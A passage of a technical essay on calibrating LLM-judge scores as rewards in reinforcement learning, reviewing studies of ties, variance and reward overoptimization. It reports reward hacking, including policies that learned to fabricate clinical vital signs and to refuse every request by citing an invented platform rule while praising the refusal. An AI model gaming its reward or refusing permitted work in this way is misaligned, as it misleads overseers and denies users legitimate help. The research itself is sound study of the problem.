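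*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) estimated how much coarse scores reduce performance in a related task, best-of-N selection, in which the judge scores several responses to a prompt and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The measure was recovery, the gain over a random pick as a share of the gain from always picking the best response. With the same amount of judge noise, recovery fell from 57.6% for continuous scores to 54.9% for 20 levels and 40.8% for 5 levels.

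Judges also produce many ties before any calibration map is applied. Landesberg asked GPT-5 for a whole number from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 distinct values. Two responses to the same prompt received the same score 66.5% of the time, while their reference labels tied 16.1% of the time. Having only 20 levels does little harm at a fixed noise level, so the more likely cause is that GPT-5 gave most responses one of a few scores. In selection, ties lead to a random choice. In GRPO, tied responses get the same advantage, so training reinforces every response tied for the top score, whether or not it deserves that score.

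### Corrections that reorder responses

Probability weighting averages the possible scores by the probability that the judge gives each. The weighted score isn't a function of the printed score, so the results above don't cover this correction. If the judge prints 4 for two responses, but puts 60% on 4 and 40% on 5 for one, and 60% on 4 and 40% on 3 for the other, the weighted scores are 4.4 and 3.6, and a pair that gave no gradient now gives one. Weighting can also reverse the order of two responses. A judge that puts 40% on 4, 30% on 2 and 30% on 1 prints a 4, but the weighted score is 2.5, which is lower than the score of a response that the judge is certain is a 3.

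Whether the new order is better depends on how accurate the judge's probabilities are. Landesberg compared two ways of getting them on 490 pairs of responses. In the first, he read the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" from the judge's output, and in the second, he asked the judge to state the probability that A was better. He then sorted the probabilities into five bins and checked how often A was the better response in each.

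| Method | Average probability in the top bin | A was better | Average probability in the bottom bin | A was better | Average error over five bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.98 | 61% | 0.03 | 31% | 0.27 |
| Stated probabilities | 0.88 | 76% | 0.17 | 12% | 0.12 |

The stated probabilities were better calibrated and separated good from bad responses more sharply. Neither method ranked pairs well in the middle of its range. Among stated probabilities, A won 53% of the time in the bin averaging 0.43 but only 46% in the bin averaging 0.69. With 490 pairs over five bins, some of this is noise. The test also used pairwise comparisons, and token probabilities over a five-point scale may behave better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a finer-grained score is more accurate.

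Averaging repeated scores is another way to break ties. When Landesberg had the judge score each response five times, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but the share on which the judge picked the best response rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

Adding response length to the map improved the ranking in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, which Landesberg co-wrote, but had mixed results in the best-of-N study. Averaged over five judges, it raised recovery by 2.6 percentage points but lowered the share of non-tied pairs that the judge ordered correctly by 3.7 points. For GPT-5 on the main dataset, that share fell from 66.3% to 58.8% with a flexible model that used such extra information, but was 66.5% with plain isotonic regression. Landesberg attributes the mixed result to length breaking many ties without regard to quality, which helps a little on average. In training,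 such a map also directly rewards the policy for changing the length of its answers.

Many judges grade several criteria and add up the results. Calibrating each criterion before the sum can change the order of the totals, even if every map is a straight line. Suppose response A scores 5 for accuracy and 2 for style, and response B scores 3 and 5. B leads by 8 to 7. If accuracy has a slope of 1 and style a slope of 0.5, A leads by 6 to 5.5. The offsets still cancel, but the slopes act as weights on the criteria. Regression sets these weights more sensibly than matching the spread does, because it gives a slope near zero to a criterion that barely predicts the human rating.

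Rescaling a judge's score can change the reward gradient when the score is added to a verified outcome. If the reward is 0.7 for a correct final answer plus 0.3 times a judge score from 0 to 3, a wrong answer with a score of 3 earns 0.9 and a correct answer with a score of 0 earns 0.7. Rescaling the score to run from 0 to 1 cuts the wrong answer's reward to 0.3 and leaves the correct answer's at 0.7. Group standardization can't remove this scale effect, because it is applied to the total reward, after the two terms are added.

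### Offsets between prompts

If a judge is more generous on some prompts than on others, a correction may subtract a different amount for each prompt. Subtracting the group mean makes this correction redundant because it already cancels any offset shared by all responses to a prompt.

Some algorithms have no group mean to subtract. The main version of REINFORCE++ can sample a single response per prompt, and it standardizes all rewards with the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch. Suppose the responses to one prompt score 0.9 and 0.7 and those to another score 0.5 and 0.3. Subtracting each prompt's mean gives advantages of +0.1 and −0.1 for both prompts. Subtracting the batch mean of 0.6 gives +0.3 and +0.1 for the first prompt and −0.1 and −0.3 for the second. The update then reinforces both responses to the first prompt and discourages both responses to the second, perhaps only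 because the judge's scores for the first were too high. Lowering those scores by 0.4 restores advantages of +0.1 and −0.1 for both prompts.

An offset that is the same for every response to a prompt adds noise to the gradient but no bias. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1, so the policy can't make every one of them more likely, and over many samples the offset's effect averages out to zero. How much the noise hurts has to be measured. Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with a reward model fitted to about 700,000 human preferences. On the benchmark Chat-Arena-Hard, REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 with one response per prompt and GRPO scored 46.8 with four, so omitting the group mean did no visible damage there.

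For harder tasks such as multi-step tool use, they recommend subtracting the group mean and then dividing by the batch-wide standard deviation. They object to GRPO's group standard deviation because it approaches zero when all the responses score alike, which makes the advantages explode. But a standardized advantage can't exceed √(G − 1) in a group of G responses, or about 2.6 in a group of eight. The real problem is that scores of 0.801 and 0.800 produce the same +1 and −1 as scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Dividing by the batch-wide standard deviation keeps the second gap larger than the first, so the size of the calibrated differences on each prompt still affects the gradient.

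### Why differences within a prompt matter most

Developers usually check a calibration map on pooled outputs from many prompts. When the algorithm subtracts the group mean, it can remove most of what that check measures.

Suppose a judge ignores the response and scores only the prompt. It gives every response 0.9 on easy prompts, where 90% of the policy's responses are good, and 0.1 on hard prompts, where 10% are good. With equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, its ECE is 0 and its pooled AUROC is 0.90, but every advantage is zero because all responses to the same prompt get the same score, so the policy learns nothing.

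Landesberg's main result is that real judges lean some way towards this extreme. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and four responses to each prompt from Llama models of similar quality. GPT-5 scored the responses, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference labels. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. After subtracting each prompt's mean from both, the correlation was 0.27. Picking the response with the highest score recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain over a random pick. The highest-scored response was the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

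Five other judges, tested on a shared sample of 500 prompts, showed the same gap.

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The strongest judge did much better than the rest, so the weakness isn't inherent to LLM judges. All the judges are at least a generation old, and the reference labels are only a proxy for quality.

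Averaged over the five judges, isotonic calibration raised the pooled correlation by 23% and changed recovery by −0.3 percentage points, as the algebra predicts. It also raised the within-prompt correlation by 10%, which may matter more for a policy gradient than the recovery figure suggests. Selection depends only on which response scores highest, and an increasing map can't improve that choice. But a policy-gradient update depends on how far each response's score is from the mean, and a curved map can make those distances more accurate without changing the order. Landesberg ran no training, so it is unknown whether a gain of that size would show up in a trained policy.

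The gap also depends on the task. On 512 maths problems with 32 responses each, only 30% of the variance in correctness lay between problems, and the two correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30. In the test most like an RL group, GPT-4.1-mini scored four samples from one Llama-3.3-70B policy on each of 24 prompts. The pooled correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation 0.29 and recovery 2.2%. With so few prompts the figures are rough, but they suggest that attempts by the same model are harder to tell apart than different models. When Landesberg added deliberately bad responses to the main dataset, the pooled correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, though the judge was no better at the difficult comparisons.

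A better ranking of responses within a prompt has to come from the judge, for example by asking it to compare responses directly instead of scoring them separately. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 tied 59.8% of the time with separate scores and 3.9% with direct comparison, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the separate scores tied but the labels ranked one response higher, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. However, when GPT-4.1-mini compared all pairs among four responses on 100 prompts, recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% and token use more than doubled. A tournament of comparisons may therefore yield a better or worse reward than separate scores, depending on the judge.

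### Reward variance and the speed of learning

A policy can learn slowly even from a judge that ranks every response correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) studies the variance of the reward over the responses that the policy currently produces for a prompt. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two responses drawn at random from the policy, so it includes any difference in reward between equally good responses.

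Their first theorem shows that when a language model is trained by very small gradient steps, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting V by a factor of eight therefore doubles this lower bound, which applies to the true reward as well as the judge's. When V is small, the gradient is small, and so are the higher derivatives that could make it grow quickly later.

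The second theorem compares two reward models for the same starting policy, one that ranks every pair of responses correctly and one that ranks almost none correctly. The accurate model can be arbitrarily slower at raising the true reward, because it may give the likely responses nearly equal scores while the inaccurate one separates the few responses that matter. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each possible response. The theorem doesn't show that accurate reward models are usually slow. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that a proxy reward could lead to better performance than the true reward if it induced more variance.

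Multiplying all rewards by c multiplies the variance by c², so part of this is the scale effect from the start of the section, which Razin and colleagues remove by normalizing rewards. The rest is the spread of scores within a prompt relative to the overall spread. After batch-wide normalization, an isotonic map that squeezes all scores into a narrower band does not slow learning, but one that flattens the range where most of the current policy's responses fall does slow it, even if its pooled calibration is excellent. Group standardization avoids this slowdown by giving every untied group a variance of 1, but it amplifies any noise that separates nearly equal responses.

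### What protecting the sign of the advantage does

The reversal of the middle response suggests another defence, which is to trust an update less when its sign could easily have been different. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developed a method on this basis, SignCert-PO, for reward models. They start from the assumption that reward hacking, in which the policy's score rises while its true quality stalls or falls, often comes from advantages with the wrong sign. For a small step of size η, considering one response on its own,

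change in log μ(x_i) ≈ η · A_i · ‖∇ log μ(x_i)‖²

The squared length can't be negative, so the sign of A_i alone determines whether the response becomes more or less likely.

A typical reward model computes a list of features h_i for each response and combines them with a vector of weights w to get a score. Ono and colleagues ask how far w would have to move before A_i changed sign, and find

Δ_i = |A_i| / ‖h_i − h̄‖

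where h̄ is the group's average feature vector. A response close to the group mean in score but unusual in its features has a small Δ_i, so a slightly different reward model would have pushed it the other way. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_i. Responses with a large Δ_i keep nearly their full advantage, and those with Δ_i below ε get a reversed one. The method sets ε so that a fixed share of each batch, 40% in one experiment, falls below it.

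Ono and colleagues tested this by using a larger "gold" model in place of human judgment and measuring how often it preferred the policy's output to a human-written reference. The baseline was GRPO without division by the standard deviation.

| Policy and task | Before RL | Baseline | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
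| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instructions | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO gained the most where the baseline was worst, and it showed no gain with Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries. The share of advantages with the wrong sign grew during training under the baseline and stayed lower under SignCert-PO. The method doesn't replace the KL penalty, because the true reward collapsed under both methods when the penalty was very small. The researchers also chose each method's settings using the gold model's evaluations, so someone without reliable labels would probably see smaller gains.

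SignCert-PO protects against fragile signs, like that of the raw 3 in the example, which lay just above the group mean. It does not protect against signs that are wrong but not fragile. If the reward model consistently overrates answers that agree with the user, their Δ_i can be large, and the update goes ahead at almost full strength.

One badly overrated response can also distort the advantages of the others by raising the group mean, a limitation that Ono and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose three responses deserve 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, but the judge scores the first 0.9. The group mean rises from 0.33 to 0.6, and all three advantages change sign, from −0.23, +0.17 and +0.07 to +0.3, −0.1 and −0.2.

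The radius Δ_i describes the uncorrected score. A straight-line correction doesn't change it, because the advantage and its sensitivity to w scale together, but a curved correction can reverse the advantage's sign even when w stays the same. Computing Δ_i also requires the reward model's features and final layer, which a developer can't access when reading scores from an LLM judge's answers through a paid interface.

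The table gives the effect of each type of correction on the reward's part of the update, for four ways of computing the advantage.

| Correction | Subtract group mean | Subtract group mean, divide by group standard deviation | Subtract group mean, divide by batch-wide standard deviation | Subtract batch-wide mean, divide by batch-wide standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line for all prompts | Rescales every update, like a change in β | None | None | None, unless the KL penalty is inside the reward |
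| A different offset for each prompt | None | None | None | Adds or removes noise |
| A different slope for each prompt | Reweights prompts | None | Reweights prompts | Reweights prompts and shifts their advantages |
| Strictly increasing curve, two responses per prompt | Reweights prompts | None | Reweights prompts | Can reverse signs |
| Strictly increasing curve, three or more responses | Can reverse signs of middle responses; reweights prompts | Can reverse signs of middle responses | Can reverse signs of middle responses; reweights prompts | Can reverse signs |
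| Isotonic steps or rounding | As for a curve, and no update if the whole group ties | As for a curve, and no update if the whole group ties | As for a curve, and no update if the whole group ties | As for a curve, but a tied group can still get a push |
| Probability weighting, response length, or criteria calibrated before summing | Can reorder responses | Can reorder responses | Can reorder responses | Can reorder responses |

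## Why a correction fitted before training stops holding

A calibration map improves the gradient only if it is accurate, and a map fitted on the base policy's outputs can become inaccurate during training in three ways. The share of good outputs can change, bad outputs can become more common at scores that used to indicate good ones, and scores can move into a range with no labeled outputs.

### The share of good outputs moves

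Take a judge that answers only "good" or "bad". It calls 90% of good outputs "good" (its sensitivity) and 70% of bad outputs "bad" (its specificity). What a "good" verdict is worth depends on the base rate θ:

P(good output | "good" verdict) = 0.9·θ / (0.9·θ + 0.3·(1 − θ))

| Base rate | Good outputs among "good" verdicts | Good outputs among "bad" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 3% |
| 50% | 75% | 12.5% |
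| 80% | 92% | 36% |

If half the outputs are good when a developer fits a correction, the correction might convert a judge's "good" into a 0.75 probability that the output is good, and its "bad" into 0.125. If training then raises the share of good outputs to 80%, both probabilities are too low, even though the judge's error rates haven't changed. Successful training therefore makes an old correction too strict. The correction becomes too generous if the share of good outputs falls, for example because the developer switches to harder prompts.

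Bayes' rule is simpler in terms of odds. A "good" verdict multiplies the odds that the output is good by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, whatever the base rate. Odds of 1:1 become 3:1, which is 75%, and odds of 4:1 become 12:1, which is 92%. The same holds for judges with many score levels. If good outputs keep their distribution of scores and bad outputs keep theirs, a new base rate shifts every calibrated score by the same amount on the log-odds scale:

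logit g_new(s) = logit g_old(s) + logit θ_new − logit θ_old, where logit p = log(p / (1 − p))

For a Platt curve this means changing b and leaving a alone.

The shift can still reverse an update, because adding the same amount to every score's log-odds changes the probabilities by different amounts. Suppose three responses have corrected scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The average is 0.47, so training makes the middle response less likely. If the base rate has since risen from 50% to 80%, the right scores are 0.31, 0.73 and 0.97. The middle score is now above the average of 0.67, so training should make that response more likely.

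The effect is small in short runs. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, where the frozen correction held up, the policy's test accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 76.8%. For the judge above, a change of that size would raise the value of a "good" verdict from 89% to 91%. Their result is therefore weak evidence about runs that improve the policy a lot.

Base rates also differ between prompts before any training. Suppose the policy succeeds 80% of the time on half the prompts and 20% of the time on the rest, and the judge's error rates are the same on both halves. If 75% of all "good" verdicts are right, giving each one a score of 0.75 looks perfectly calibrated overall. But the correct score is 0.92 on the easy prompts and 0.43 on the hard ones.

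Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a moving base rate with a judge of this kind. They compared five ways of estimating a model's average accuracy, which was 50%, when the only labels came from a different set of outputs, whose accuracy they varied from 25% to 75%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same on both sets. The table gives the value that each estimate approaches with plenty of data when the labeled set's accuracy is 25% and 75%.

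| Estimate | How it works | Labelled set 25% good | Labelled set 75% good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | Share of "good" verdicts | 60% | 60% |
| Labels alone | Share of good outputs in the labelled set | 25% | 75% |
| Pass rate plus average error | Adds the labelled set's average gap between label and verdict | 40% | 60% |
| Calibration map | Replaces each verdict with its average label in the labelled set | 32% | 66% |
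| Error-rate correction | Undoes the judge's sensitivity and specificity | 50% | 50% |

Only the error-rate correction survives the shift. It goes back to a 1978 method for screening tests:

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge passes 78% of the trained policy's outputs, the estimate is (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 80%. A developer can put this estimate into the log-odds formula to update the map without new labels.

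The estimate is noisy because dividing by 0.6 magnifies every error in the inputs. With these error rates and a raw pass rate of 30%, Lee and colleagues need about 200 labels for a confidence interval narrower than 0.1. The estimate also relies on the judge's error rates staying the same, and they warn that response length or style may change them. Suppose the true accuracy is still 50%, but bad outputs now pass 60% of the time instead of 30%. The raw pass rate is then 75%, and the formula estimates an accuracy of 75% instead of 50%.

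### Training multiplies the outputs that the judge overrates

Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a simple mathematical model in which a judge looks nearly perfect on the base policy but is dangerous to train on. Good outputs have a true value of 0 and receive a score of 0. Bad outputs have a true value of −1 but receive a positive score, γ. The base policy produces bad outputs with probability ε, so the judge's average error (true value minus score) is −ε(1 + γ).

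With ε = 1% and γ = 1, the average error is only −0.02. Under the exponential formula, the share of bad outputs after training is

ε · exp(βγ) / (ε · exp(βγ) + 1 − ε)

| Optimization pressure β | Bad outputs | Average judge score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 1% | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 7% | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 1.00 | −1.00 |

At β = 5, the average gap between the score and the true value has grown from 0.02 to 1.2. Training on the true values at the same β would have cut bad outputs to 0.007%.

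Starting with few bad outputs gives little protection. They make up half of all outputs once β reaches log((1 − ε)/ε) / γ, which is 4.6 here. If they were ten times rarer at the start, β would only have to reach 6.9.

Correcting the average error does not help here because it subtracts 0.02 from every score, and the offset cancels out of the advantages. Every output that scores 1 is bad, so a map fitted score by score would reveal the problem if the labelled set contained a bad output. But a random sample of 100 outputs contains one bad output on average, and 37% of such samples contain none, so it matters where the labels come from. If the sample does contain one, that output has a high score but a low label, so isotonic regression gives every output the same corrected score. The policy then learns nothing, which is the safe result here.

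In this model, a response scored 1 is always bad, both before and after training. More generally, under the exponential formula, training doesn't change the relative frequencies of two responses to the same prompt if they have the same score, so the average label at that score on that prompt stays the same. When a map is fitted on many prompts together, the average label at a given score can change.

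A correction that is exact before training can fail afterward, even if the judge doesn't change, because undeserved high scores can have more room to grow than deserved ones. Suppose a policy answers one question correctly half the time, and the judge scores the correct answers 0.9 and the wrong ones 0. The policy never answers a second question correctly, but 1% of its answers sound convincing and score 0.9, while the rest score 0. Of all the answers that score 0.9, 50 in 51 are correct, so the map sets g(0.9) = 0.98. Training on the calibrated score can at most double the share of high-scoring answers to the first question, from 50% to 100%, but can increase the share on the second a hundredfold. At β = 5, high-scoring answers already make up 58% of the answers to the second question, and only 63% of all answers that score 0.9 are correct. At β = 10, only 50% are.

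Real training can also go wrong in a way the formula leaves out, because the formula only reweights responses, while a gradient step changes parameters that all responses share. Two responses with the same score can therefore gain different amounts of probability, and the policy can learn kinds of response that the base policy would almost never produce. Even a very large sample of the base policy's outputs is unlikely to contain them.

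### Scores move past the labels

A labelled set provides no direct evidence about how to correct scores that none of its outputs received. Suppose the set has equal numbers of outputs with raw scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and their average labels are 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5. After training, most outputs score 0.9, where the set has no labels.

| Map | Value at 0.7 | Value at 0.9 | Value at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
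| Linear regression | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Platt scaling | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Quantile matching | Highest label in the set | Highest label in the set | Highest label in the set |

The regression line and the Platt curve continue a trend that the labels support only up to a score of 0.7. The other two maps stay constant above that score, which is also an assumption. If outputs that score 0.9 are worth only 0.3 because the policy exploited the judge, the Platt curve overestimates their quality by 0.37 and the isotonic map by 0.20. If the higher score reflects better outputs, the isotonic map underestimates their quality.

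The two kinds of map also affect the gradient differently. Once every response in a group scores above 0.7, the isotonic map gives them all the same reward, and the policy learns nothing more from that prompt. The Platt curve and the regression line keep rewarding higher scores, although no labels support doing so in that range. For training, a cautious developer might therefore prefer a map that flattens out, even if a curve fits the labelled outputs better.

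Scores can also pile up at the end of the judge's scale, and no calibration map can separate responses that have the same score. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a simple version of this for a reward that combines a judge's score for a chain of reasoning with whether the reasoning leads to success when another model executes it. If the judge gives every response in a GRPO group the same score, the combined reward ranks them by execution success alone. The paper warns that such a judge may fail to distinguish fluent but flawed reasoning from useful reasoning. If the scores are nearly constant and the judge is the only source of reward, group standardization amplifies the noise in the remaining differences.

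### What a function of the score can't do

The developer could refit the calibration map g using new labels for the trained policy's outputs, but g would still take only the judge's score as input. If one response scores 0.9 because of its quality and another scores 0.9 by exploiting a flaw in the judge, g gives both the same corrected score, even after refitting.

For example, if deserved 0.9s have a true label of 0.9 and undeserved ones have a true label of 0.1, the calibrated value of a 0.9 is 0.82 when 90% of them are deserved and 0.5 when half are. A group might contain one deserved 0.9, one undeserved 0.9, and a third response whose score and true label are both 0.6.

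| Response | Advantage from true labels | Advantage with g(0.9) = 0.82 | Advantage with g(0.9) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved 0.9 | +0.37 | +0.07 | −0.03 |
| Undeserved 0.9 | −0.43 | +0.07 | −0.03 |
| Deserved 0.6 | +0.07 | −0.15 | +0.07 |

The old map reinforces the good response and the bad one equally. The refitted map discourages them equally. Both maps are calibrated for the outputs they were fitted on. (The refitted one has to be free to go down as the raw score rises. Isotonic regression would pool the 0.6s with the 0.9s and leave all three advantages at zero.)

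Lowering the level is still useful because it removes the incentive to produce more 0.9s of either kind. If the reward also includes a verified outcome or a KL penalty, the lowered judge score has less weight relative to that term. The developer also gets an accurate estimate of average output quality. But to reward the deserved 0.9 more than the undeserved one, the developer needs either another input that separates the two or a different judge.

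### Evidence from training runs

Most experiments on this problem train a policy directly on the scores of a judge or reward model, with no calibration map in between. They show how a judge's errors grow during training, but we can only infer the effect on a fitted map.

The classic measurements are from 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy reward models, optimized policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score after RL followed

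R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the formula returns to zero, the initial policy's score, at e ≈ 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their peak came later and higher.

They recalibrated the proxies only after the runs, by rescaling the scores to fit the gold model's confidence. They noted that this couldn't affect best-of-n selection and probably wouldn't have affected RL, which agrees with the algebra for linear corrections. They also found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping, because it limited how far the policy drifted but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

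Gao and colleagues also worked out what would happen if the proxy's error were pure noise. Let the proxy score be the true score X plus independent noise Z, with both normally distributed and averaging zero. Then

E[X | proxy score = v] = v · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

When the true reward and the error have equal variances, an output that scores 2 has a true reward of 1 on average. The formula is a linear calibration map that shrinks each score, and it stays correct no matter how strongly training favours high scores. With this kind of error, the true reward would always rise with the proxy, but it fell in their experiments, so at least some of the proxies' errors were of a different kind.

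Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of labels. In their model, no policy trained from M comparisons with a KL divergence of at most K from the base policy can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the log term, moving the policy further can't raise this ceiling. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the log term from 7.6 to 14.5, so a thousand times as many labels justify about twice the drift and at most 38% more gain. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. An LLM judge starts with knowledge that a reward model has to learn from comparisons, so the numbers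 don't carry over to a calibration set. They do suggest that a small set of labels can't justify pushing a policy much further.

**Agreement before training predicts little.** In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained smaller judges to reproduce the 0-to-9 scores of a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, and others gave a score at once. The researchers then trained three policies on these judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

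Most policies trained on judges that didn't reason eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from those judges. Their gold scores had dropped by the end, for every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges only delayed the drop, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. At that point a calibration map couldn't separate good outputs from bad ones, since nearly every output has the same raw score.

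The judges' agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set was a poor guide to what happened in training:

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, trained by RL only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, trained by RL only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
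| 4B, reasoning, first trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rises |
| 8B, reasoning, first trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rises |

Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, times 100. The two 4B judges differ by less than a point in agreement but had opposite results. A calibration set drawn before training is the same kind of test, so a good fit on it can't rule out either result.

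The rising gold scores didn't reflect better outputs either. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge. In all of them the policy refused the request, cited an invented platform rule that forbade it, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge scored these outputs highly, and rewriting its prompt to target this behavior didn't help. GPT-4.1, a different judge on a different benchmark, preferred this policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A map fitted to the gold judge's labels would have looked well calibrated throughout. So when the reference label comes from another model, calibration can fail without any sign in the data.

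The gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly, probably after the policies had found the trick. Agnihotri and Kapoor's run lasted only 100 steps. Steps aren't comparable across set-ups, but a correction that holds early in a run may not hold later.

The closest test of a corrected judge is Dandapanthula and colleagues' experiment with clinical notes, although the correction there was a rewritten rubric, not a calibration map. A model revised the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes from the base policy. The judge rewarded recorded vital signs and overrated notes that invented them, but the base policy rarely invented them. During training on the revised judge, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. Quality as scored by a stronger reference model fell from 0.651 to 0.563, while the original judge's completeness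 score rose. Eight notes is a very small sample, but a larger random sample would still have contained few notes with invented vital signs.

**The judge's error rates can change during training.** Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this directly on grade-school maths problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy answered the problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained the policy to favour the accepted answer in each pair over the rejected one. Zhou checked the answers against a hidden key and made the policy answer without reasoning, so that it was usually wrong.

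Over three runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. In the run that Zhou reports in detail, the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers before and after training, but its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%. Accuracy barely changed in that run, so this increase accounts for nearly all of the rise in overall acceptance. To rule out a change in the judge, Zhou scored the new answers to a subset of 128 problems with the original, untrained judge. It accepted 89% of the wrong ones, up from 65%. The new wrong answers were shorter and cleanly laid out, with arithmetic errors.

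Before training, 28% of accepted answers and 3% of rejected ones were correct. A map that assigned those two values to answers after training would estimate accuracy at about 27%, fairly close to the true 20%. The error-rate correction, which stayed valid when the base rate changed, would estimate it at about 92%. The map would not have changed the training, however, because accepted answers would still score above rejected ones and DPO would have received exactly the same pairs.

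Using other judges didn't solve the problem. Zhou gave the same answers to judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

Training the policy on the unanimous verdict of the three judges was even worse. The three went from accepting 41% of the policy's wrong answers to 73%, and Qwen3-14B, which was not part of the reward, went from 56% to 85%. Zhou explains this by extending the limit on score-only maps to panels of judges. If each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, so is any rule that combines their verdicts and never counts an acceptance against an answer. Such a rule is also nearly certain to accept a wrong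 answer when every judge is.

The size of the effect depends on how often the policy is wrong. Only wrong answers can be falsely accepted, so the judge's pass rate can't exceed the true accuracy by more than the policy's error rate. When Zhou let the policies reason first, their accuracy was 76% to 88% and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only 0.09 to 0.13. There was no inflation on a set of factual questions. In a replication with a Gemma policy, three of five runs showed the effect. Agnihotri and Kapoor may have seen no drift partly because their policy was right about three quarters of the time. In addition, 57% of their groups contained eight right or eight wrong answers, so the judge had no true differences to reward in those groups.

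Changing how the judge reached its verdict did work. When told to recompute the answer and reject if unsure, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing cut this to 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. A judge that commits to an answer independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was 7%. When Zhou used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

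The method needs a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, it made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. The method also needs a final answer that a program can compare, which a clinical note or a legal brief doesn't have.

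## Checking calibration on the current policy's outputs

When no program can compare final answers, a developer can only check whether a calibration map still holds by labeling some of the current policy's outputs and comparing the labels with the map's predictions.

### The transport audit

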